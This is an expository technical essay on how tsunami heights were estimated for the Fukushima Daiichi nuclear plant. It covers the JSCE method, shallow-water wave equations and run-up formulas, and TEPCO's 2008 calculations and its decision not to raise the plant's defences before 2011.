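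Seismologists still disagree about whether a great earthquake makes another one in the same place less likely for a time. Nanjo and colleagues found that the slope *b* in the source area of the Tohoku earthquake fell to about 0.6 before 2011 and stayed near 1 afterwards. At *b* = 0.6, about one in 16 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more reaches magnitude 9, compared with one in 100 at *b* = 1. Laboratory experiments link a low *b* to high stress in the rock. Nanjo and colleagues conclude that stress on the fault has fallen and will take many centuries to recover, and that great earthquakes there recur at fairly regular intervals. Kagan and Jackson reject the idea that a great earthquake makes its own zone safe, and list pairs of earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 or more that struck nearly the same place within a short time.

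If Nanjo and colleagues are right, a return period calculated from a constant rate now overstates the danger off Tohoku and understates it off eastern Hokkaido, where *b* has been falling since about 2008 and the last magnitude 9-class earthquake was in the 17th century.

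## From an assumed earthquake to the water level at the site

Once planners have chosen the largest earthquake they will consider, tsunami engineers simulate how high it would raise the sea at the site. They assume a movement on a fault, calculate how it lifts the sea floor, and follow the resulting wave across the ocean and onto land. From 2002, Japanese nuclear operators had a manual for this, *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan*, from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE).

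### From the fault to the sea floor

In the simulation, the fault is a flat rectangle on which the rock slips by the same distance everywhere. Its dimensions determine the earthquake's magnitude:

$$M_0 = \mu L W D, \qquad \log_{10} M_0 = 1.5\,M_w + 9.1$$

Here *L* is the length of the fault, *W* its width, *D* the slip and *μ* the stiffness of the rock. Their product $M_0$ is the seismic moment, in newton-metres. JSCE represents the largest known earthquake off Fukushima, from 1938, by a fault 100 km long and 60 km wide that slips by 2.3 m. With a stiffness of 5 × 10¹⁰ newtons per square metre, the magnitude comes to 7.8, close to the manual's maximum of 7.9 for that stretch of the trench. The 2011 earthquake broke an area of about 500 by 200 km, according to the manual's successor, JSCE's *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan 2016* (2016). A fault of that size has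 to slip by about 8 m on average to produce magnitude 9.0.

A formula from the theory of elasticity uses the fault's slip, depth and tilt to calculate how far the sea floor rises or falls. The simulation then starts with the water surface in the same shape as the displaced sea floor. This treats the movement as instantaneous, which usually makes little difference because even a great fault finishes moving within about two minutes. This step is linear, so engineers can add up the effects of several faults.

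Real faults slip unevenly, and for the same seismic moment, uneven slip usually produces a higher maximum run-up than uniform slip. JSCE compensates by choosing the magnitude that makes the simulation match the recorded heights. For Pacific earthquakes, this magnitude is generally larger than the one seismologists get from seismic waves.

The manual also includes a formula by the seismologist Katsuyuki Abe for quick estimates without any simulation. For the Pacific coast it is

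$$\log_{10} H = 0.5\,M_w - 3.3$$

where *H* is the tsunami height in metres, averaged over some tens of kilometres of coast, on the worst-hit stretch. The result is 4.5 m for magnitude 7.9, 6.3 m for 8.2 and 16 m for 9.0. JSCE recommends the formula only for screening, since it ignores the shape of the sea floor and coast. Still, it gives a sense of how much depends on the assumed earthquake, because each extra unit of magnitude multiplies the height by about 3.2.

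### Linear and nonlinear wave equations

A tsunami in the open sea is tens to hundreds of kilometres long, while the ocean is only a few kilometres deep. In such a long wave, the water moves almost horizontally and at nearly the same speed from surface to bottom. Two quantities are then enough to describe the wave at each place: the height *η* of the surface above its normal level and the speed *u* of the water. If *h* is the normal depth and *g* the acceleration of gravity, the nonlinear shallow-water equations in one horizontal direction are

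$$\frac{\partial \eta}{\partial t} + \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[(h+\eta)\,u\big] = 0$$

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + u\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} + g\,\frac{\partial \eta}{\partial x} = 0$$

According to the first equation, the surface rises wherever more water flows in than out. According to the second, water accelerates down the slope of the surface. The linear form is

$$\frac{\partial \eta}{\partial t} + \frac{\partial (hu)}{\partial x} = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + g\,\frac{\partial \eta}{\partial x} = 0$$

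The linear model drops two terms. Without *ηu* in the first equation, it calculates the flow as if the depth were always *h*, even under a crest. Without $u\,\partial u/\partial x$ in the second, it leaves out the way moving water carries its own momentum. Models for shallow water usually also need a term for bottom friction.

In the deep ocean, both dropped terms are negligible. A wave 1 m high in water 4,000 m deep adds 0.025% to the depth. The wave travels at $\sqrt{gh}$, or about 710 km/h, while the water moves at 5 cm per second.

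### Shoaling and Green's law

A tsunami slows down as it enters shallower water. The front slows before the back does, so the wave gets shorter and its energy is packed into less water. The energy in each metre of the wave's length is proportional to $\eta^2$ and travels at $\sqrt{gh}$. If the slope reflects little energy and friction removes little, the product $\eta^2\sqrt{h}$ stays constant, and so

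$$\frac{\eta_2}{\eta_1} = \left(\frac{h_1}{h_2}\right)^{1/4}$$

This is Green's law. It gives the following heights for a wave that is 1 m high at a depth of 4,000 m:

| Water depth | Wave speed | Wave height | Height as a share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 m | 710 km/h | 1.0 m | 0.025% |
| 200 m | 160 km/h | 2.1 m | 1% |
| 50 m | 80 km/h | 3.0 m | 6% |
| 10 m | 36 km/h | 4.5 m | 45% |

The linear equations assume that the wave is small compared with the depth, which is no longer true at a depth of 10 m. At the shoreline, Green's law would give an infinite height. JSCE requires the nonlinear equations wherever the water is shallower than 200 m. At 200 m, the height of this wave would still be only about 1% of the depth.

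In the nonlinear equations, a crest travels faster than a trough because the water under it is deeper. The front of the wave therefore steepens, and the wave may break. *Runup of nonlinear asymmetric waves on a plane beach* calculates that steep-fronted waves reach further inland than symmetric waves of the same height and length, and offers this as a partial explanation for the inland reach of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. *Runup of tsunami waves in U-shaped bays* (2010) reports that troughs grow faster than crests near the shore. Linear theory does not predict this, although it still predicts the travel time well.

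A deep trough can leave a power station's pumps without cooling water, so JSCE's method produces a lowest water level as well as a highest. In one example in *Long Wave Dynamics along a Convex Bottom* (2008), a wave that starts out 11 cm high runs up to 5.7 m and then draws the sea down by 17 m.

### Run-up on a beach and at a wall

Run-up is the highest ground elevation that the water reaches. Synolakis and Deb (1988), in *On the maximum runup of cnoidal waves*, showed that the linear and nonlinear equations give exactly the same maximum run-up for a wave that climbs an even slope without breaking, although the linear equations are least valid at the shoreline. Their proof uses a change of variables that turns the nonlinear equations into a linear one. Near the shore, the two descriptions differ only by terms that contain the speed of the water, and these terms vanish at maximum run-up because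 the water's edge is momentarily still.

For a solitary wave, which is a single hump of water, they give the run-up as

$$\frac{R}{d} = 2.831\,\sqrt{\cot\beta}\,\left(\frac{H}{d}\right)^{5/4}$$

where *R* is the run-up, *H* the wave's height offshore, *d* the depth there and *β* the angle of the beach. Doubling the wave's height multiplies the run-up by about 2.4, although the formula can be derived from linear equations. The reason is that a taller solitary wave is also shorter from front to back. The formula agrees well with laboratory measurements on slopes between 1 in 1 and 1 in 20.

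On gentler beaches the result applies to fewer waves. On a slope of 1 in 100, a solitary wave breaks if its height is more than about 0.3% of the offshore depth. Most tsunamis are much longer than solitary waves of the same height, and *Runup of tsunami waves in U-shaped bays* notes that they usually reflect from the coast without breaking. So linear theory can give a good estimate of the highest point the water reaches on a simple beach, but it cannot describe how deep the water is or how fast it moves on the way there.

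A vertical wall raises the water further because it reflects the wave, and the incoming and reflected crests briefly overlap. In linear theory, the water then rises to exactly twice the height of the incoming wave. It can rise higher than that for two reasons.

One is that engineers often know the wave's height only at some distance offshore, and the wave grows on the way in. Kanoglu and Synolakis, in *Long Wave Runup on Coastal Structures*, an earlier paper by the two critics of Fukushima's defences, derived the formula

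$$R = 2\left(\frac{d}{h_w}\right)^{1/4} H$$

where $h_w$ is the depth at the foot of the wall. This is Green's law with a doubling at the end. A wave 2 m high in 50 m of water would reach 7.1 m at a wall that stands in 5 m of water. The formula agreed well with their measurements in a 23 m flume, where they used a model of a beach near Boston with a wall behind it.

The other reason is nonlinear. A tall crest brings more water and more momentum to the wall than the linear equations allow for. Over a flat bottom, the nonlinear shallow-water equations give a rise of

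$$R = 4(h+\eta) - 4\sqrt{h(h+\eta)}$$

as long as the wave does not break. For a small wave this is again twice *η*. For the 4.5 m wave in 10 m of water it is 9.8 m instead of 9 m. Nonlinear waves also change shape when they hit a wall. In a simulation in *Numerical modelling of surface water wave interaction with a moving wall* (2017), a tall solitary wave did not fully recover its original form after reflection, as a linear wave would have.

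### Flooding on land

Once water is on land, "tsunami height" can mean the level of the water surface, the depth of the water above the ground, or the run-up. *Outline of Tsunami Occurred in Fukushima* puts the run-up at Fukushima Daiichi at about 14.5 m, based on marks on sloping ground. The differences can matter for design. In a post-2011 assessment of another of its plants, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO calculated a maximum of 6.8 m in front of the water intake but 7.6 m for the run-up.

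Synolakis and Kânoğlu consider the depth of the water at plant level the most useful measure for design. This depth is also hard to calculate, because objects smaller than the simulation's grid cells can affect it. Even run-up varies over short distances. After the 1992 tsunami in Nicaragua, surveyors found fourfold differences in run-up between places less than a mile apart.

A simulation can treat the coastline in two ways under JSCE's method. It can put an infinitely high wall there, which reflects the whole wave and keeps the land dry, or it can let the water advance from cell to cell over the real ground. Where water pours over a breakwater, the manual calculates the flow as

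$$q = 0.35\,h_1\sqrt{2gh_1}$$

for each metre of the structure's length, provided the water behind it is low enough. Here $h_1$ is the height of the water above the top. Water 1 m above the top sends over about 1.6 cubic metres per second for each metre of length, and water 4 m above it about 12. A linear extrapolation from the smaller figure would give only half of that.

### The JSCE method of 2002

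The engineers first search historical records for tsunamis that affected the site. They build fault models for the most important ones, simulate them, and compare the results with recorded heights along the coast. At each place they divide the recorded height by the calculated one. The geometric average of these ratios must lie between 0.95 and 1.05, and their geometric standard deviation must be below 1.45. This test is fairly loose for any single site. If the ratios follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a model can pass even though the tsunami was at least 1.45 times as high as calculated at about one place in six.

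Next the engineers choose the earthquakes to plan for. The manual divides the sea off eastern Japan into eight segments and sets each segment's maximum magnitude to that of the largest earthquake known there. These maximums range from 7.7 to 8.6. JSCE reasoned that on coasts where great earthquakes recur, the largest possible one in each segment would already have occurred. The earthquake statistics for the Japan Trench show that the record is too short to support this.

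The engineers then vary the fault's position, depth, compass direction, tilt and direction of slip, within limits such as one standard deviation of past values. To save computing time, they vary the most influential quantities first and adjust the rest only for the worst case found so far. They do not vary the magnitude directly. The manual lists combinations of segments as something to vary only for the Nankai Trough in the south, and leaves that entry blank for the Japan Trench. A study of the Japan Trench that followed the manual would therefore never have simulated an earthquake that crossed from one segment into the next, as the 2011 earthquake did.

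The engineers take the run with the highest water at the site and add the average high tide. The result must exceed every recorded and calculated historical tsunami height at the site, and the simulated heights together must exceed those recorded along the nearby coast. Past tsunamis that left no recorded heights in the area do not count, so these requirements are easier to meet on a coast with few old records.

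JSCE added no separate margin for error. The manual acknowledges that even a simulation that is right on average has a 50% chance of falling below the true height, but JSCE knew of no established way to decide how much to add. Instead, it used the worst of many runs, which on average gave twice the height of historical tsunamis.

Doubling the water height gives a real margin against a somewhat different earthquake of the same size. But by Abe's formula, it corresponds to an increase of only 0.6 in magnitude. Starting from magnitude 7.9, it covers earthquakes up to about 8.5. To cover a magnitude 9.0 earthquake, the height would have to be multiplied by 3.5.

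The manual also left out tsunamis from landslides and volcanoes, and it dealt only with water levels. JSCE explained in 2016 that it had used the largest recorded tsunami as the benchmark because estimation methods were still developing, and that it had expected engineers to add new knowledge as it became available. The 2016 edition adds probabilistic analysis and covers tsunamis from landslides, as well as flooding and the force of the water on land.

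### The critique of the 2010 study

TEPCO presented its last tsunami study before the accident at a symposium in November 2010. The study gave a water level of 5.7 m, the figure the company already used, made up of a 4.4 m tsunami and a 1.3 m tide. Synolakis and Kânoğlu infer from the presentation that the simulation used the nonlinear shallow-water equations on seven nested grids, with cells ranging from 4,320 m across in the open sea to 20 m at the plant. TEPCO did not name the computer model in the presentation, and Synolakis and Kânoğlu could not tell whether anybody had tested it against standard cases. But on the evidence they had, linear equations were not the reason TEPCO underestimated the tsunami.

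They object mainly to the assumed source, an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 just offshore. (JSCE's manual gives 7.9, perhaps partly because JSCE fits its magnitudes to tsunami heights.) They argue that good practice is to assume that the largest earthquake known in a region can happen anywhere along its coast, an idea they trace to a 1975 paper by the Japanese seismologist Masataka Ando. Following this practice would have meant assuming a magnitude of at least 8.2. By Abe's formula, that would more than double the height of the wave, from 4.4 m to nearly 10 m before adding the tide.

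They were also puzzled that the study found almost the same height for this earthquake as for a magnitude 9.5 off Chile. The match is plausible, since the Chilean tsunami of 1960 reached 3.1 m near Fukushima and Abe's formula gives 2.8 m for a nearby magnitude 7.5. But it shows how weak the assumed local source was, because it implied that the plate boundary next to the plant could cause no higher a tsunami there than one across the Pacific. Using a database of simulated tsunamis, Synolakis and Kânoğlu found that other places around the Pacific could send waves up to three times as high towards the plant as the area of Chile's 2010 earthquake, so the Chilean source was not a worst case either.

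They considered the 20 m grid too coarse to resolve the breakwater of a harbour measuring about 535 by 685 m. A simulation of a similar-sized port in Crete in the same year used 2 m cells. However, 20 m was finer than the roughly 25 m that the JSCE manual recommended for a simple coastline. It also met the manual's rule for harbours, that cells be at most a fifth of the entrance's width, if the entrance was at least 100 m wide. The objection is therefore partly to the manual. Nobody has shown how much a finer grid would have changed the 4.4 m result.

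They criticise TEPCO most sharply for apparently not calculating run-up or flooding on the plant's grounds. TEPCO's study seemed to assume that a tsunami rises like water in a bathtub, so that the highest level near the shore was also the highest on land. If 4.4 m was the height of the incoming wave, doubling it for reflection at a wall and adding the tide would give 10.1 m, just above the ground at Units 1 to 4. But if the simulation had a reflecting wall at the coastline, which JSCE's method permits, the 4.4 m already included the reflection, and doubling it would count the reflection twice.

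Synolakis and Kânoğlu think that an experienced reviewer would have distrusted the result without repeating the calculation. Between 1992 and 2010, earthquakes of magnitude 7.1 to 8.8 caused 20 tsunamis, whose maximum heights on land ranged from 3 to 30 m. Old chronicles say that the tsunami of 869 turned the plain near Sendai into a sheet of water, and a wave of 4.4 m at the shore is unlikely to have done that. Such comparisons matter because small tsunamis at a site cannot confirm a flooding calculation. Engineers can use recordings of a small earthquake to test several assumptions about how the ground will shake in a large one, but a tsunami that stays below the sea wall provides no information about overtopping.

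### Whether better equations would have helped

After the accident, regulators and engineers in the United States reviewed the tsunami defences of American plants and discussed, among other things, which equations to use. In the shallow-water equations, long waves travel at the same speed whatever their wavelength. In reality the shorter ones lag behind, so a wave gradually spreads out into a train of waves, an effect called dispersion. Boussinesq-type models include dispersion through extra terms.

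In a 2011 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Geist, Lynett and colleagues argued that shallow-water models cannot simulate dispersive waves, which could dominate in tsunamis that come from landslides or travel a long way. JSCE had made a similar point about distant tsunamis in 2002 and expected dispersive models to become more accurate than nonlinear models without dispersion. But it thought dispersive models were unnecessary in principle for calculating water levels from nearby earthquakes. Near the shore, a tsunami can split into several short, steep waves that raise the run-up, an effect that shallow-water models don't reproduce. When engineers use the same equations to fit a fault's slip to recorded heights, the fitted slip is larger to make up for the missing effect. This works for tsunamis similar to the recorded ones but may not work for a much larger one.

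Synolakis and Kânoğlu call the interest in dispersive models "bagatellomania" (the worship of trifles), a term from a paper on failed simulation projects. They argue that modellers add refinements while ignoring a far larger uncertainty in the tsunami's source. In every real tsunami that they know of, the shallow-water equations were also the more cautious choice, because dispersion lowers the wave. NOAA has tested its shallow-water model on every significant tsunami since 2003, and the results showed excellent agreement with deep-ocean buoys, apart from errors of a few minutes in arrival times. No dispersive model has a comparable record. For the only landslide tsunami with field observations, in Papua New Guinea in 1998, both kinds of model predicted the maximum run-up equally well. Dispersive models may also need up to 25 grid points per wavelength, or one every 2 m for waves 50 m long,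 yet modellers run them on kilometre-sized cells far offshore.

The claim that shallow-water equations are the cautious choice may not hold everywhere. The splitting that JSCE describes is a dispersive effect that raises run-up, and Synolakis and Kânoğlu themselves cite a 2014 paper by Viotti, Carbone and Dias on extreme run-up caused by nonlinear dispersion to support their point about vertical walls. One landslide is also a small sample. But Synolakis and Kânoğlu's priorities look right for Fukushima. Raising the assumed magnitude from 7.5 to 9.0 multiplies the wave height by 5.6 in Abe's formula, and TEPCO could have simulated the larger earthquake just as easily with the equations it apparently used.

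## What TEPCO calculated and decided before the 2011 tsunami

In the spring of 2008, TEPCO's engineers simulated a larger earthquake. They took the fault model of an 1896 earthquake that had caused a great tsunami further north, moved it to the trench off Fukushima, and found that the water could reach 15.7 m on the south side of the plant. TEPCO did not raise its defences in response. Its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012) gives the company's reasons. The report is an interested party's account, but most of the numbers come from it, and the company's critics use it too.

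### The design heights from 1966 to 2009

When TEPCO obtained the permit for Unit 1 in 1966, Japan had no specific rule on tsunamis at nuclear plants. The engineers based the design on the highest water level on record at Onahama port, 3.122 m, from the Chilean tsunami of 1960. A former employee later told the company's investigators that engineers had expected the largest tsunamis to come from nearby earthquakes until the Chilean one changed their minds. The known earthquakes south of Sendai were small, and the straight coast at Fukushima has no narrow inlets to amplify a wave.

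The site was originally a bluff about 30 m high (some accounts give 35 m). TEPCO cut it down to 10 m for the reactor buildings of Units 1 to 4 and to 4 m for the seawater pumps. Two articles in a Japanese civil engineering magazine, from 1967 and 1971, explain the choice. The upper part of the bluff was crumbly sandstone, and the reactors needed a foundation on the mudstone 4 m below the reference mark. The engineers calculated that the total cost of excavating the site, the foundations and the access road was lowest with the ground at around 10 m. A low site also made it cheaper to pump up cooling water and easier to land heavy equipment from ships. The engineers also considered typhoon waves and tsunamis, and 10 m looked ample next to the design tsunami height of 3.122 m, but the margin of almost 7 m was largely a by-product of the earthworks.

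TEPCO revised the tsunami height several times after that, always measuring from the Onahama mark:

| Date | Calculated height | Assumed tsunami | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.122 m | Chile 1960, as recorded at Onahama | Pumps at 4 m, buildings at 10 m |
| 1994 | 3.5 m | Chile 1960, simulated | None |
| 2002 | 5.4–5.7 m | Earthquake off Shioyazaki, on the Fukushima coast, by the JSCE method | Raised pumps by 20 cm, sealed openings in buildings |
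| 2007 | About 5 m | Fukushima Prefecture's model for disaster planning | None |
| Spring 2008 | 8.4–10.2 m at the intakes, 15.7 m south of Units 1 to 4 | Earthquake of 1896, moved to the trench off Fukushima | Asked JSCE to study the source |
| December 2008 | 7.8–8.9 m at the intakes | Two models of the tsunami of 869 | Asked JSCE to study the source, searched for deposits |
| February 2009 | 5.4–6.1 m | As in 2002, with newer data on the sea floor and tides | Modified the pumps again |

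The 2002 increase came from the JSCE method, and the 2009 increase came from better maps of the sea floor and newer tide records. The assumed earthquake remained the same.

The final report of a study group at Japan's Association for the Study of Failure (Yoshioka, Fuchigami and Iino 2016, *福島原発における津波対策研究会・最終報告書*) adds two estimates that TEPCO's list omits. In 1997, because simulations have errors, the ministry in charge of nuclear power asked utilities what would happen if a tsunami reached twice the calculated height. TEPCO answered in 2000 that the calculated height at Daiichi was 5 m, so twice that was 10 m, and that the seawater pumps would stop at 6 m. The National Land Agency's 1999 flood map of the site shows water 4 to 5 m deep on the seaward side of Units 1 to 4 and up to 1 m deep behind them. Yoshioka and colleagues infer that the mapmakers assumed a tsunami of 8 m at the shore,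 which then ran up onto the 10 m-high ground.

The pumps carry the reactors' heat to the sea. Without them, the fuel eventually melts unless operators find another way to cool it, so Yoshioka and colleagues treat 6 m as the height at which TEPCO should have expected a severe accident. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami flooded seawater pumps at a plant in India, Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), orally asked utilities to consider adding margin where the pumps had little. The request reached TEPCO's chief nuclear officer, Ichiro Takekuro, and the company began research on watertight pump motors.

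### The government's 2002 assessment

In July 2002, five months after JSCE published its manual, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published a long-term assessment of the Japan Trench. The Headquarters concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along the trench from Sanriku in the north to Bōsō, near Tokyo, including the stretch off Fukushima, where there was no record of one. It put the chance of one occurring somewhere along the trench within 30 years at 20%.

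The assessment concerned "tsunami earthquakes", which cause higher tsunamis than their magnitude would suggest. The best-known example is the Meiji Sanriku earthquake of 1896. Synolakis and Kânoğlu list its magnitude as about 7.6, but its tsunami reached 38 m in places and killed 22,000 people. Measured by energy, the earthquake in the assessment would be about half a magnitude unit smaller than 8.2.

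A 20% chance in 30 years corresponds to one such earthquake about every 134 years. If, for illustration, a quarter of them struck close enough to Fukushima to threaten the plant, the return period there would be about 540 years, and the chance of at least one during 50 years of operation would be 9%. In the IAEA's comparison of design bases for earthquake shaking, the median recurrence time was 10,000 years.

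TEPCO had reasons to doubt the assessment. Many seismologists still believed that the plates off Fukushima slipped past each other without causing large earthquakes. The Headquarters had no fault model for that stretch, so nobody could calculate a wave height from the assessment alone. In January 2006 the Central Disaster Prevention Council, which draws up the government's disaster plans, left the trench off Fukushima out of its scenarios because it planned only for earthquakes that had happened before, especially those that recur.

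A probabilistic assessment can include a disputed opinion without fully accepting it. Analysts ask experts how much weight each view deserves, then multiply the earthquake rate under each view by its weight. If the experts gave the Headquarters' view a weight of one half, the 540-year earthquake in the example would count as a 1,080-year earthquake. It would disappear from the hazard curve only if its weight were zero. JSCE worked on such a method from 2003 to 2005 and included the Headquarters' view in it. According to TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*, the company then tried the method and published the result at an international conference on nuclear engineering in July 2006. The paper used Fukushima as its example and related tsunami height to the yearly probability of exceeding it.

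TEPCO did not use this curve for design and relied instead on a deterministic method that gave the Headquarters' earthquake no weight. It later explained that the method behind the curve was still experimental and that the experts' opinions produced too wide a range of results to apply easily. A wide range is expected when the record is short. TEPCO mentioned the paper in its 2012 account but gave none of the probabilities.

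### Where the two 2008 figures apply

In September 2006 the government revised its seismic guidelines and told utilities to recheck their plants. The new guidelines covered extremely rare tsunamis that it was still appropriate to assume could occur, but didn't explain how to identify them. TEPCO's civil engineers worried that the 2002 assessment could hold up the review, so they calculated what it would mean for Fukushima. They used the fault model of the 1896 earthquake, with a magnitude of 8.3, because it was the most severe one for the site.

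Accounts of the accident give the result as either 8.4 to 10.2 m or 15.7 m, but both come from the same calculation. The lower figures are water levels in front of the cooling-water intakes, on the seaward east side. The 15.7 m figure is the highest flood level on the south side of the ground where Units 1 to 4 stand.

Yoshioka and colleagues cite an unpublished April 2008 document in which the highest simulated water level in front of Units 1 to 4 was 9.3 m, just below the ground at 10 m. The 10.2 m figure must therefore apply to Units 5 and 6, where the ground is at 13 m. So in the simulation, no water came over the front of the site. It entered from the south and flowed round to the buildings, where its depth was only a fraction of the roughly 5 m reached in 2011. Yoshioka and colleagues do not know why the water rose so much higher to the south than at the front, but suspect that the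 simulated breakwaters sheltered the front.

| Place | Ground level | 2008 calculation | March 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the intakes (east side) | 4 m at the pumps | 8.4–10.2 m | About 13 m |
| Around Units 1 to 4 | 10 m | Up to 15.7 m on the south side | 11.5–15.5 m, and 16–17 m in places to the southwest |

TEPCO estimated the 13 m by fitting a simulation to the traces of the 2011 tsunami, because the earthquake and tsunami had disabled the gauges. The 2008 calculation was nearly right for the south side and about 3 to 5 m too low for the east side. Even the calculation's lowest figure, 8.4 m, was well above the level at which the seawater pumps would stop.

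### The decision not to build a seawall

On 10 June 2008 the civil engineers presented the calculation to Sakae Muto, then deputy chief nuclear officer, and Masao Yoshida, general manager of their department. The managers asked for details of the hazard and for ways to reduce the run-up.

The engineers returned on 31 July with a rough proposal for an offshore breakwater. It would cost several tens of billions of yen and take about four years to build, and they had not examined whether it was feasible. Even if no water passed over it, it would lower the water at the pumps by only 1 or 2 m. A longer breakwater would greatly reduce the run-up at the buildings, and a seawall several metres high on the 10 m ground could then block the remaining water. When asked about reflected waves, the engineers acknowledged that the breakwater might send a larger wave towards neighbouring communities.

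Muto and Yoshida decided to ask JSCE to study which earthquakes utilities should assume along the trench. TEPCO would keep using JSCE's 2002 method until JSCE had an answer. They considered the plant safe in the meantime because they believed the method was conservative, and they thought the government's assessment was too vague to act on without a fault model. They reported the decision to Takekuro.

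The experts TEPCO consulted disagreed. One could not rule out a great earthquake off Fukushima and thought TEPCO should include it in the recheck, while another called this a difficult question. A member of the Headquarters advised that a utility could either take countermeasures or ignore the assessment, but would need positive evidence to ignore it. Employees who had worked on the calculation later described the resulting tsunami heights as unrealistic. TEPCO also feared that measures without an agreed basis would delay the regulatory review and force the company to repeat work.

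TEPCO had reason to be cautious about the exact heights, because a calculation with a borrowed fault model can easily be wrong by several metres. But the lack of a model was no evidence that the earthquake was unlikely, and by waiting, TEPCO in effect assigned it a rate of zero. JSCE received the formal request for a study in June 2009, almost eleven months after the July meeting, and the study was to last until March 2012. At the Headquarters' rate, the chance of such an earthquake somewhere along the trench between the meeting and the end of the study was 2.7%. With four more years for construction, the chance over the whole period would have been about 5.5%.

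### The evidence from the tsunami of 869

The design heights also didn't reflect all the historical evidence. The Jōgan tsunami of July 869 flooded the plain around Sendai, north of Fukushima. A 1974 catalogue by Soloviev and Go gives the earthquake a magnitude of about 8.6 and its tsunami one of the highest intensities in Japan, and cites 19 studies of the event, the earliest from 1868. Synolakis and Kânoğlu point to this catalogue in response to some defenders of the plant's design, who have argued that nobody had documented the tsunami before 2001. Around 1990, geologists identified sand that the tsunami had left on the Sendai plain. TEPCO cited one of their papers in its 1994 review, but concluded from it that the Jōgan tsunami had been no larger than one in 1611, which was less of a threat to Fukushima than the Chilean tsunami.

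Seismologists can estimate the source of an ancient tsunami by adjusting a simulated fault until the water covers every place where they have found such deposits. In October 2008 the seismologist Kenji Satake gave TEPCO a draft paper with two possible models of the fault that caused the 869 tsunami. He and his colleagues had fitted the models to deposits around Sendai and Ishinomaki, and they recommended surveys in Fukushima to determine how far south the source extended.

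TEPCO ran both models in December. Its 2012 report gives tsunami heights of 7.8 to 8.9 m at the intakes of Daiichi and its sister plant Daini, while Synolakis and Kânoğlu give 8.7 to 9.2 m. The higher figures seem to be for one model at Daiichi alone, since Yoshioka and colleagues reproduce a TEPCO table for that model with a maximum of 9.2 m, at Unit 6. According to a note to the table, these results leave out the JSCE method's variation of the fault, which would add 20% to 30%. With this addition, 8.7 to 9.2 m becomes 10.4 to 12.0 m, higher than the ground at Units 1 to 4.

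TEPCO then looked for tsunami deposits along the Fukushima coast. By March 2010 it had found them up to about 4 m above sea level in the north of the prefecture, but none in the south between Tomioka and Iwaki. It concluded that Satake's models did not match the evidence and that the tsunami's source needed more research. The lack of deposits in the south is weak evidence against a high tsunami, because sand shows only the minimum distance the water travelled, and erosion or building can remove it. The plant site had no deposits to find because it was a high bluff in 869. Yoshioka and colleagues add that a government survey published in 2008 had found tsunami deposits at Namie, about 5 km north of the plant.

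In June 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a geologist on a government review panel, asked why TEPCO's interim report did not mention the Jōgan earthquake. TEPCO's answer covered only ground shaking, and NISA deferred the discussion of tsunamis to the final report. TEPCO had not announced a date for that report, but planned internally to submit it between 2011 and about 2015.

In early 2011 the Headquarters was preparing a revised assessment, due in April, that included a passage on the Jōgan tsunami. On 3 March TEPCO told the responsible ministry that it wanted to prevent misunderstandings, because the position and size of the tsunami's source were still unsettled. On 7 March, four days before the 2011 tsunami, TEPCO presented the results of both 2008 calculations to NISA. NISA said it might issue instructions later but did not order immediate measures. TEPCO's account describes a 2009 meeting about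 the Jōgan results, but no meeting before 7 March 2011 at which NISA was shown the 15.7 m figure.

Synolakis and Kânoğlu instead say that TEPCO used the March meeting to report the 2009 estimate of 6.1 m, and that it had taken no action on that estimate. But TEPCO says it modified the pumps in 2009. The table that Yoshioka and colleagues reproduce is dated 7 March 2011 and contains Jōgan results, which supports TEPCO's account of what the meeting was about.

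### Onagawa

Tohoku Electric Power Company's Onagawa plant was the nuclear plant closest to the source of the 2011 earthquake. The tsunami was about as high there as at Daiichi, roughly 13 m, but the plant stood on ground at 14.8 m, so the main wave did not reach the buildings. All three reactors shut down safely.

In 1968 a committee of Tohoku Electric's civil engineers interviewed local people and concluded, from the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933, that the highest likely level at Onagawa was about 3 m, almost the same as the design height at Fukushima. The committee also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611. Because nobody knew how high these had been at Onagawa, the company allowed extra height and chose 14.8 m as a matter of judgement, without having predicted a tsunami of 13 m. TEPCO later treated such gaps in the record as a reason to wait for better data.

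Later calculations gradually came to support this judgement. In 1987 a simulation of the 1611 tsunami gave 9.1 m at Onagawa. In 2002 the JSCE method gave 13.6 m, because its manual assigned earthquakes of magnitude 8.3 and 8.6 to the sea off Sanriku. The same method gave 5.7 m at Daiichi. Synolakis and Kânoğlu find it inconceivable that experienced engineers would accept such different design earthquakes for plants so close together.

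TEPCO compared the plants in its own defence. At Daiichi, the ground was higher than the latest design tsunami by 39% of its elevation, at Onagawa by only 8%. The arithmetic is correct, but it shows how little such a margin is worth when the estimate underneath is wrong. Daiichi had 3.9 m to spare above its design tsunami and flooded. Onagawa had 1.2 m and stayed mostly dry. It was also lucky, because the earthquake lowered its ground by 1 m to 13.8 m, which left less than a metre above the water. (TEPCO's table puts the Onagawa tsunami at 13.8 m, which would leave nothing.)

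A modest precaution was enough at Tokai Daini, a plant about 100 km south of Daiichi. After Ibaraki Prefecture drew up a new tsunami model, the plant's operator raised the design height from 4.9 to 5.7 m and built a 6.1 m wall to protect the seawater pumps. Ibaraki's model had not predicted the 2011 earthquake either. Workers finished the wall on 9 March 2011, and two days later the water reached 5.4 m.

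### Would a wall built to the 2008 estimate have worked?

If TEPCO had built its defences to match the 2008 calculation exactly, it would have put a high wall on the south side of Units 1 to 4 and little or nothing in front of them, where the calculated water level peaked 0.7 m below the ground. In 2011 the water also came over the front, on the east side, which such a wall would have left open. The magnitude 9.0 earthquake released about 11 times as much energy as the simulated magnitude 8.3 earthquake and raised the sea along a far longer stretch of coast.

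If TEPCO had approved a breakwater on 31 July 2008, four years of construction would have finished in the summer of 2012, more than a year after the tsunami. Even a finished breakwater might not have survived. The tsunami largely destroyed the one at Kamaishi, further north, which was the largest and deepest in the world and had cost nearly $1.5 billion.

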